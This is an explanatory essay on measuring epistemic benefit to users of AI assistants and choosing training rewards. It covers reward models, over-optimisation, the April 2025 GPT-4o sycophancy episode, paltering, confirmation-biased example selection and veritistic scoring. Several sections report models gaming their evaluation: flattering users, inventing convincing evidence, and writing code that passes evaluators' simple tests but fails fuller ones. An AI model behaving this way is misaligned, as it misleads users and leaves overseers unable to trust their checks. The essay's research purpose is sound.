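# What counts as epistemic benefit to users of AI assistants, and how training targets should be chosen

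## From a user's beliefs to a training reward

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that generates text, which a developer has adapted to answer questions and carry out requests. People ask assistants about their health, money, work and studies, and come away with a new belief, more or less confidence in an old one, or sometimes a skill. An epistemic benefit is an improvement in what a user believes, how confidently they believe it, how well they understand it, or how well they can find things out. Developers shape assistants largely by scoring their responses and training them to produce responses that score higher. Anyone who wants an assistant to provide epistemic benefits therefore has to express those benefits as a number at some point, and there are several numbers to choose from.

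### How a score changes a model

After its initial training, a language model can only continue a text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to turn it into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on examples of questions with good answers, then collects people's preferences between competing answers, and finally applies reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to the scores its behaviour earns. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that last stage works. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developer rates them using reward signals, then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

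Suppose the model writes four responses to one prompt and they score 2, 5, 6 and 7. In one common version of the method, the training program subtracts the average, which leaves −3, 0, +1 and +2. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the wording of the +2 response more probable and that of the −3 response less probable. Information about the user affects this process only through the score, and the score doesn't show why a response earned it. The model therefore drifts towards whatever earned the 7, whether that was accuracy or an opening compliment.

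People cannot rate every response in a training run, so developers build a reward model: a second model that predicts human or AI ratings, and whose predictions serve as the reward signal. In the standard form that Lambert describes, raters see two responses to a prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is

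P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If responses 1 and 2 score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that the rater picks response 1 is about 82%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, which is about 0.20 for response 1 and 1.70 for response 2. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score any response to any prompt cheaply and without a person present. However, it has learned only which answers the raters preferred under the conditions in which they rated them.

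Developers usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer, and says that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025, a change in those weights probably helped make an update to GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

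### The answer and the user afterwards

Some scores rate the answer on whether it is true, cites real sources and is complete. A checker with the text and the facts can assign these scores without a user. Other scores depend on what the user believes after reading the answer, how sure she is, what she can explain and what she does next, so they require a user or something that stands in for one.

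True answers often produce true beliefs, but they can also mislead. Suppose an investment assistant correctly tells a customer that a fund has historically shown strong returns, but omits the high risks. The statement would pass a fact-check, yet the customer is left with a false idea of how safe the fund is. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example for paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. The paper also estimates the harm by relating the value of evaluators' choices in a virtual shop to the kinds of misleading language in the assistant's replies. For small models trained for user satisfaction, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.89 on the paper's utility scale, against 0.53 for claims without evidence. Before that training, the two had been about equally harmful. The estimates come from a regression in one artificial setting, so the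 exact figures should not carry much weight, but paltering ranked as the most harmful kind of misleading language after training.

Users can also fail to gain what a model knows even when nobody misleads them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied self-diagnosis among 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and gave some of them a chatbot to consult. The models do well on medical benchmarks, but the researchers' summary says that the people who consulted them would have been better off with online searches or their own judgement.

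"The user afterwards" can also be measured in different ways, and the results can disagree. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with assistants that each had an assigned answer to argue for. The researchers chose the questions so that participants started at 50% accuracy. After the final conversations, accuracy was 47%, although the assistants had persuaded participants of the assigned answer 79% of the time and moved their confidence towards it by 33 percentage points on average. A developer who measured only users' confidence would have recorded a large gain.

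Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turn the distinction into a formula. They describe the world as a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0), and the listener's beliefs as a number for each fact. "Belief misalignment" is the change in the total distance between beliefs and facts over a conversation, divided by the number of things the speaker said. If a house has no garage, a buyer whose belief that it has one goes from 0.5 to 0.9 has moved 0.4 away from the truth, even if the seller only talked warmly about where one might park. When people rated 60 such dialogues for deceptiveness, their ratings correlated more closely with this measure (0.79) than with a count of false statements (0.61). Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a reward in training, so a property of the listener can be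 a reward signal in practice, although the listeners in their work were language models.

### One question and four answers

To illustrate the differences, suppose a user has started taking a supplement to lower her blood pressure and asks an assistant whether it works. Suppose also that the published trials, taken together, support a 30% chance that it does. The assistant might reply in any of four ways.

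- Answer A agrees with her: the supplement is a sensible choice and should help.
- Answer B says flatly that the supplement does not work.
- Answer C says that there is about a 30% chance that it works, and summarises the trials.
- Answer D leads her through the trials one at a time and then asks for her own estimate.

Nobody in the story knows whether the supplement works, so a checker cannot mark A or B true or false. The checker can compare C with the trials, but D may contain no verdict to check. Each answer's effect on the user also depends on things outside the text, such as what she believed before, whether she reads a summary to the end, and whether she does the exercise in D.

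A developer could want any of six things from this exchange. The first is approval, which means that the user likes the answer or prefers it to another. The second is true belief, so that she ends up with more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the supplement. The third is calibrated confidence, which means that her credence, the probability she gives to a claim, fits the evidence. About three in ten of the claims she holds at 30% should then turn out true. Proper scoring rules are the standard way to grade this. The fourth is better decisions about pills, diet and doctors, which require her to accept the assistant's answers when they are right and reject them when they are wrong. The fifth is understanding, which means that she can apply what she learned about these trials to a different remedy. The sixth is a lasting ability, which she still has months later without an assistant.

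### Target, proxy and measurement

Each of these is a training target, the quality that a developer wants training to increase. None of them is a number yet, so the developer uses a measurable quantity, the proxy, in its place. A measurement is the result of applying the proxy to particular people at a particular time. If the target is a credence that fits the evidence, the proxy might be the gap between 30 and the percentage the user types after the chat. The measurement then comes from what 500 users typed, including those who entered 50 because they had no idea.

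A noisy measurement and a poor proxy need different remedies. Collecting data from more users averages out the noise, but with a poor proxy it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Anyone measuring benefit to users has to make four choices, and much disagreement between studies comes from differences in those choices.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) scores belief shift from −100 to +100, with positive values meaning movement towards the AI's stance. That is a reasonable way to study influence, but as a training reward it would encourage persuasion regardless of truth, since a user who moves 40 points towards an AI's false claim scores the same as one who moves 40 points towards a true one.

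A figure that the user types straight after the chat shows what she could repeat at that moment. A month later, she may have forgotten the trials and kept only the impression that the supplement was "promising". Only a later test can show whether an ability lasts, and it has to be unaided, meaning that she takes it without access to the assistant.

Measuring the benefit requires a baseline. If she already put the chance at 30% and still does, testing her only afterwards gives the assistant credit for a perfect result that it did nothing to bring about. The baseline can be her own earlier belief or, more demandingly, what she would have concluded from other sources. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* compared people randomly assigned to use one of three language models with a control group who looked for help elsewhere.

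The last matter is how to judge the benefit to the user. The judge could be the user herself, a doctor or another model, and some claims could be checked against a measurement such as a blood-pressure reading. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be grasping it. The evaluators gave positive feedback because they believed the hand had succeeded. A user who rates how much an answer taught her has much the same problem, because she has to judge her new belief using that belief.

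### Over-optimisation

A proxy that is good when a developer adopts it can become bad during training. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the proxy after the target has stopped improving or begun to fall. In the invented figures below, the proxy is the average score from a reward model, and the target is the share of users whose belief ends up close to what the evidence supports.

| Stage of training | Proxy: average reward-model score | Target: users whose belief fits the evidence |
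|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40% |
| 1 | 61 | 49% |
| 2 | 69 | 54% |
| 3 | 75 | 52% |
| 4 | 80 | 45% |
| 5 | 84 | 36% |

Up to stage 2, the model learns to write clearer answers, which raters prefer and users can follow. By then it has made most of that gain, and the easiest way to raise the score further is to drop caveats and sound more confident. The score keeps rising while users' beliefs get worse, until at stage 5 they are worse than before training began. Someone who watched only the middle column would see steady success. Even someone who checked the proxy against the target at stage 1 would have had good reason to trust the proxy, because both were rising. That check was sound for the responses the model wrote at the time, but training changes which responses the model writes.

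Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does get better at scoring well, even on new prompts, but the score is the wrong target. He connects this with Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

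Researchers can observe the pattern directly if they make the target computable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) does this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. Proxy reward models learn from the gold model's preferences, and the researchers track the gold score while training a model to score well on a proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the finding that the gold score first rises roughly as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its starting point, and then declines. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have shifted.

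The usual safeguard follows from this. Developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, or set a limit on it, so that the model stops before the decline. Aouad and colleagues worked out where the limit should lie. In their model, with a divergence limit of *K* and a reward model built from *M* comparisons, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible responses and *p* is the share of those responses that suit a given prompt. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is slow. Leaving *p* and the constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this form closely.

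These findings don't fully carry over to the supplement question. In the experiments, the gold model both supplies the preferences and defines success, so the only error under study is the reward model's imperfect copy of those preferences. A real assistant is also subject to a second error, the difference between what raters prefer and what benefits the user. Collecting more comparisons reduces the first error but not the second, because every new comparison records the same kind of judgement.

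## User approval as a measure of benefit

Approval is the easiest target to quantify because users can give it with one click. Developers collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes on single responses, side-by-side preferences between two responses to the same prompt, and satisfaction ratings that score a response or a whole conversation on a scale. Each form has its own weaknesses. For example, thumbs votes come only from users who bother to click, and a user shown two bad answers still has to prefer one.

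There is still a good case for using approval. Ratings cost very little to collect, and they concern the questions people actually ask. Users also know things that no outside judge knows, such as what they meant by a question and whether the explanation was pitched at their level. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on approval for personal advice, but accepts that it works well where people can judge success at once, as with a clear explanation or working code. OpenAI describes thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The assistant may have ignored half the question or sent the user to a menu that doesn't exist. These ratings are some of the most direct reports of failure available to developers.

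### What the user cannot see

The user with the blood-pressure supplement is badly placed to rate the answers she might get. Answer A agrees with her and is overconfident, but to recognise the overconfidence she would have to know how likely the supplement is to work, which is what she asked. She cannot tell whether A left out the unfavourable trials, or whether the assistant would have argued the opposite to someone who began by sounding doubtful. She also does not know what she will remember next month. She can see the answer's tone, length and apparent confidence, and she can compare its conclusion with what she already thought. If a true answer and a false one look alike in those respects, she has no reason to rate them differently.

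Some users notice when an assistant flatters them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed discussions from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People there had tested the assistant on subjects they knew well, compared its answers with books and other chatbots, or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question. One had deliberately given it weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Such checks take prior knowledge or extra work, so few users are likely to have made them before rating a response with a thumbs up or down. People who write about flattery on Reddit are probably also more alert to it than most users.

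It also matters whether the rater wrote the question. The newsletter Interconnects published a suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response. For a user who has bought a supplement, giving answer A a thumbs-down would mean admitting that she may have wasted her money, while a paid rater reading her question has not bought any.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

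OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The April 2025 update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and so likely amplified the shift. This could happen without any change to the primary signal itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the signal from users' thumbs ratings scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the signals are weighted 70% and 30%, the candid answer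 scores 0.5 points higher overall. If they are weighted equally, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have isolated the signal's effect. Memory was another possible cause, since it had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update also launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. The episode is good evidence that thumbs data can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't establish how much the data contributed here.

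Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the developer compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked it. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later described as the wrong call.

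The A/B tests were weaker evidence of benefit to users than they looked, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts thumbs-up, whether or not its users are better off. Part of the testers' job, by contrast, was to compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's published rules, which discourage sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process,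 give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI has since done some of this. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback, without specifying how, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which the company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used that score as a reward signal. The sycophancy score on its offline test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and in preliminary measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The router,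 which decides which GPT-5 model answers a question, continued to learn from user approval in the form of preference rates, along with measured correctness and users' switches between models.

Those are the company's own figures, and a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on a similar score. Outside research gives them some support. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers in New York and London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI has retired, and that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

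Giving way to users on ordinary questions seems more persistent. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, with no special instructions and with instructions that put accuracy first. On a benchmark of opinions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without the instructions and 54.8% with them. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 59.6% without the instructions and 81.9% with them.

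### Evaluators who looked for errors and missed them

ChatGPT's users had no particular reason to look for mistakes. An obvious remedy is to ask raters to check whether an answer is correct, and to pay them for accurate judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well such raters judge answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

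In the reading comprehension task, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words) and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Evaluators who had the passage got three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a problem, and computing and engineering students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. The researchers already knew the right answer in both tasks, so they could compare approval, here the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, with actual correctness.

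For the reading task, the researchers trained one model using a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests. The resulting reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

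| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

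Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators' judgments ended up less accurate than chance. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

The trained models had become better at passing evaluators' checks. In the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence, picked out fragments of the passage that helped their case, and argued consistently for wrong answers. The untrained model had sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of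 the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, to test whether the training method itself was the problem. Correctness then improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the number of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The problem therefore lay mainly in the reward. In the reading task, however, the model was rewarded for correct answers but not for its explanations, and it did not learn to help people see that its answers were correct. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure".

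The models in these experiments had about 7 billion parameters and were weak by present standards. The time limits also made the evaluators' work harder, although ordinary users often give an answer less than three minutes. Later work has found related problems in other settings. Liang and colleagues' result on paltering, for instance, also came from training for user satisfaction. OpenAI warned in 2025 that reasoning models may learn to "trick" fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. When it had people verify factual claims in GPT-5's answers, they agreed 75% of the time with an automated grader that could search the web, and inspection showed that the grader tended to correctly find more errors than they did. None of this work repeats Wen and colleagues' experiment on a current model, but it gives little reason to think that human checkers have caught up with the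 models.

### True evidence chosen to fit the user

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that an assistant can make even a reasonable user overconfident without telling her anything false. They model the user as a Bayesian, who assigns a probability to each hypothesis and, after each new piece of evidence, shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely.

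The user starts with some evidence *d*₀, forms beliefs *p*(*h* | *d*₀) over the possible hypotheses *h*, picks one of them, *h*\*, and mentions it to the assistant. An unbiased assistant ignores *h*\* and returns an example *d*₁ from the world as it is. A sycophantic one returns an example drawn from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), which is what the world would produce if the user were right. The user doesn't know this, and updates as she would on any independent evidence:

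*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) · *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

An assistant that gives users examples matching their guesses can make them more confident in a false belief. Suppose a hidden rule is either narrow ("numbers that go up by 2") or broad ("any even numbers"), and the broad rule is the true one. Ordinary examples such as 8-10-12 fit both rules, while surprising ones such as 2-8-14 fit only the broad rule. Suppose also that the narrow rule always produces ordinary examples and the broad rule produces them half the time. A user who thinks the two rules are equally likely guesses the narrow one, and the assistant gives her an ordinary example. Her confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 67%. After three such examples, she is 89% confident in the wrong rule. If the assistant had drawn three examples from the true rule, there would have been a seven-in-eight chance of at least one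 surprising example, which would have refuted her guess.

If 100 users start with the same 50% belief in the narrow rule and half guess each rule, the 50 who guess the narrow rule all see an ordinary example and move to 67%. Of the 50 who guess the broad rule, 25 see an ordinary example and also move to 67%, while 25 see a surprising one and drop to 0%. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%. With an unbiased assistant, half of all users would have seen a surprising example and the average would have fallen to 33%, closer to the truth.

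Batista and Griffiths prove in general that the updated belief equals the starting belief when averaged over the hypotheses users might mention and the examples they might get back: E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The assistant's examples reflect the world only through what users already believed, so they add no new information about it. Yet each user becomes more confident in her own guess as she sees more examples. This happens even without vanity or bias, as long as she assumes that the assistant chose its examples without regard to what she had said.

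The researchers tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then supplied a new sequence, and the participant guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences, all of which were supposed to satisfy the true rule.

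| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour, with no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants' thinking but was given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The default chatbot did about as badly as one designed to confirm people's guesses. The results on confidence are clearer than those on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was small enough to be due to chance. The gap between default and random sequences was large, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Most people who saw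 random sequences never found the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least learned that their first guess was doubtful.

The puzzle took about five minutes and the stakes were low, so the size of the effect may be quite different for beliefs about politics or health. Dropout was also uneven, with about 16% of those who saw random sequences giving no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those who saw confirming ones. Batista and Griffiths did not report approval ratings, and they name training on human feedback as only one possible cause of the default behaviour. A model might also treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. The study does show that a conversation can consist of true statements, feel productive and still leave the user worse calibrated. A reward based on the user's rating or on a check of each statement would not detect this.

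### Do users prefer sycophantic answers?

Most recent experiments suggest that users like sycophancy, at least for personal matters, so their approval may not correct it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, in both hypothetical scenarios and live conversations, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

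In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, unlabeled and in random order. The sycophantic assistant was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study, people rated the sycophantic assistant well above the neutral one for emotional support but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. A developer who asks users which assistant they prefer therefore rewards the feeling of being understood. Asking about the advice instead might remove some of the sycophantic model's advantage, but users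 still couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed.

Naveed and Fain found a less straightforward pattern when they assigned about 400 people to discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini or to get its feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy than the default. Versions instructed to be more sycophantic did no better than the default. An extreme version, whose accuracy under pressure on the benchmark had collapsed to 8.7%, received ratings similar to the default's. On this evidence, more flattery doesn't always raise users' ratings, but users do rate an assistant lower when it holds to its position.

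The lower ratings do not establish that participants were penalizing accuracy. The policy topics had no agreed answer, so participants were not rating the accuracy that the benchmark had measured, and the instructions may have made the model blunter as well as more independent. With roughly 50 people per version in each study, the studies could also have missed small differences. The final emails were of similar quality whichever version people used, so in that task the lower ratings for the accurate assistant did not correspond to any detectable difference in the work.

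A user who prefers a warm answer does not necessarily prefer a worse one. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a response is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue, the response moves towards it, and this damages something like factual grounding, calibration or necessary correction. By that standard, an assistant can sympathise with someone who is worried about her blood pressure, and she can like the sympathy, as long as the assistant still gives her the 30% figure. Noshin and colleagues found that some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma wanted affirmation. But a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up alone whether the user is rewarding sympathy or a false reassurance that came with it.

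### Would longer-term satisfaction repair the signal?

OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o episode by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The idea has some appeal because a user who enjoys one compliment may be tired of them after a month, and would then rate flattery lower than she did at first. Fortune quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but that users hate flattery once it is everywhere. Many of the Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study were irritated by constant praise.

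Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those with an assistant discussed personal topics with it every other day. Users continued to find conversations with the sycophantic assistant more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging assistants, felt better after them and had stronger intentions to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it. At the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were a little less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users might tire of such an assistant over a longer period, and this one may have been less grating than GPT-4o at its worst. But a developer who trained on users' satisfaction after three weeks instead of their first impressions would still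 have rewarded the sycophantic model.

Return visits have the same weakness. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for, but it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People might also return because the assistant has become an easier confidant than their friends, and a count of visits cannot distinguish between these reasons.

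Delayed ratings are also hard to use in practice, because when a reward arrives late, it is hard to tell which action earned it. Anderson and colleagues call this a problem of credit assignment. Suppose that one misleading answer lowers a user's monthly satisfaction by 0.1 points on average, and that ratings vary between users with a standard deviation of 1 point. A developer would need about 1,600 users who saw the answer and 1,600 who did not for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Training requires scores for an enormous number of responses, so developers are likely to rely on whatever signal arrives quickly and often, usually approval in the moment.

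Even unlimited data would not remove the main difficulty. Later ratings help with faults that users eventually notice, such as tiresome praise or advice that visibly fails. But in Batista and Griffiths's model, more rounds of agreeable evidence make the user more confident, so she has less reason to complain. Unless she has learned how things turned out, her later rating draws on the same mistaken belief as her first. The woman who was told that her supplement should help may still be taking it a year later, entirely satisfied, without ever having measured her blood pressure.

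## True beliefs

The woman who is still happily taking her supplement a year later would do well on any measure of satisfaction. A developer would have to compare her beliefs with the truth to discover that something had gone wrong. A developer who uses true belief as the training target makes that comparison directly.

### Goldman's measure

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, proposes judging the practices through which people influence one another's beliefs, such as giving testimony or choosing what to publish, by whether they tend to lead people to the truth. His *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) includes communication technologies among the things to assess, so it can easily cover AI assistants. His approach rests on veritism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines as the claim that only true belief has final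 epistemic value and only false belief has final epistemic disvalue.

Goldman rejects agreement as an alternative goal to true belief, because a community that agrees the earth is flat has achieved nothing intellectually. He accepts that other values can outweigh truth. Veritism therefore covers only epistemic benefit, and a user may reasonably want other things from an assistant too.

His measure uses degrees of belief. If a claim is true and someone's credence in it goes from 0.40 to 0.80, she has gained 0.40. If the claim is false, the same change is a loss. With several questions, one can write the benefit of a conversation as a weighted sum:

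B = Σ w(q) · [a₁(q) − a₀(q)]

Here a₀(q) is the user's credence in the true answer to question q before the conversation, a₁(q) is her credence in it afterwards, and w(q) is the weight of the question, with the weights adding up to 1. (Scoring credences in this straight-line way encourages overconfidence, a defect that proper scoring rules repair.)

Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that evidence should raise this score under certain conditions. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance that she has a disease, and takes a test that is right 80% of the time whether or not she has it. A positive result raises her credence that she has the disease to 80%, and a negative one lowers it to 20%. If she has the disease, she has an 80% chance of ending at 80% and a 20% chance of ending at 20%, so on average her credence in the truth rises from 50% to 68%. The average gain is the same if she is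 healthy.

The proof assumes that she updates by Bayes's rule, that she does not start out certain, that the evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and that she is right about how likely it would be under each. The users in Batista and Griffiths's model don't meet the last condition, because they don't know that the assistant picks its examples to fit their guesses.

### Which questions, and how much each one counts

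Suppose a large new trial shows that the supplement does not lower blood pressure. Suppose also that the supplement is unsafe to take with another medicine the woman uses. After a long chat with an assistant, her credences in the true answers change as follows.

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the supplement lower blood pressure? | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Is it safe with her other medicine? | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
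| In what year did the first trial begin? | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.85 |

If the three questions get equal weight, the conversation scores +0.35, mostly because she learned a date. If the date gets no weight and the other two questions get equal weight, the score is +0.10. If the question about her other medicine gets a weight of 0.8, because a mistake there could put her in hospital, the score is −0.08. Whether the conversation counts as a success depends on the weights, which the facts about the supplement do not determine.

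Goldman's own answer is that a belief has value only when it answers a question that interests the person, as Olsson (2011) explains in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*. But the woman may never have wondered about her other medicine. If a developer counts only the questions she asked, an assistant can leave her with a dangerous false impression without lowering its score, much like the investment assistant that described a fund's returns and omitted its risks. It seems better to also count the questions she would care about if she knew what was at stake, although somebody then has to judge what those are.

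The developer also has to choose the test questions independently of the conversation. If the test covers whatever the assistant discussed, a model can raise its score by steering people towards subjects where they know little and the answers are easy, such as the dates of trials.

Scoring more than one person raises a further weighting problem. In an example Olsson takes from Goldman, four people consider a true claim. A practice raises three of their credences (from 0.40 to 0.70, 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.20 to 0.80) and lowers the other from 0.90 to 0.60. The average rises from 0.55 to 0.75, so the practice counts as good, even though the person who knew most at the start has become much less sure of the truth. An assistant that brings everyone towards a middling level of knowledge could score well on average while making its best-informed users worse off.

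### Whose answer key

Calculating the score requires knowing the true answers. Goldman grants that these may be hard to find, but thinks it is still worth saying clearly what a good practice would achieve, just as a company should specify the qualifications for a job even if it struggles to tell which applicants have them. Olsson replies that if nobody can ever tell whether an applicant meets the specification, writing it was a waste of time.

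Olsson's way out is to notice that one can often evaluate a practice without knowing the answer in the case at hand. A friend who is a meteorologist may be just as reliable on wet days as on dry ones. Asking her is then equally good whether or not it will rain tomorrow, and we can say so today. Where reliability does depend on the answer, as with many medical tests, Olsson takes an expected value:

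V = P(p) · V(if p is true) + P(not p) · V(if p is false).

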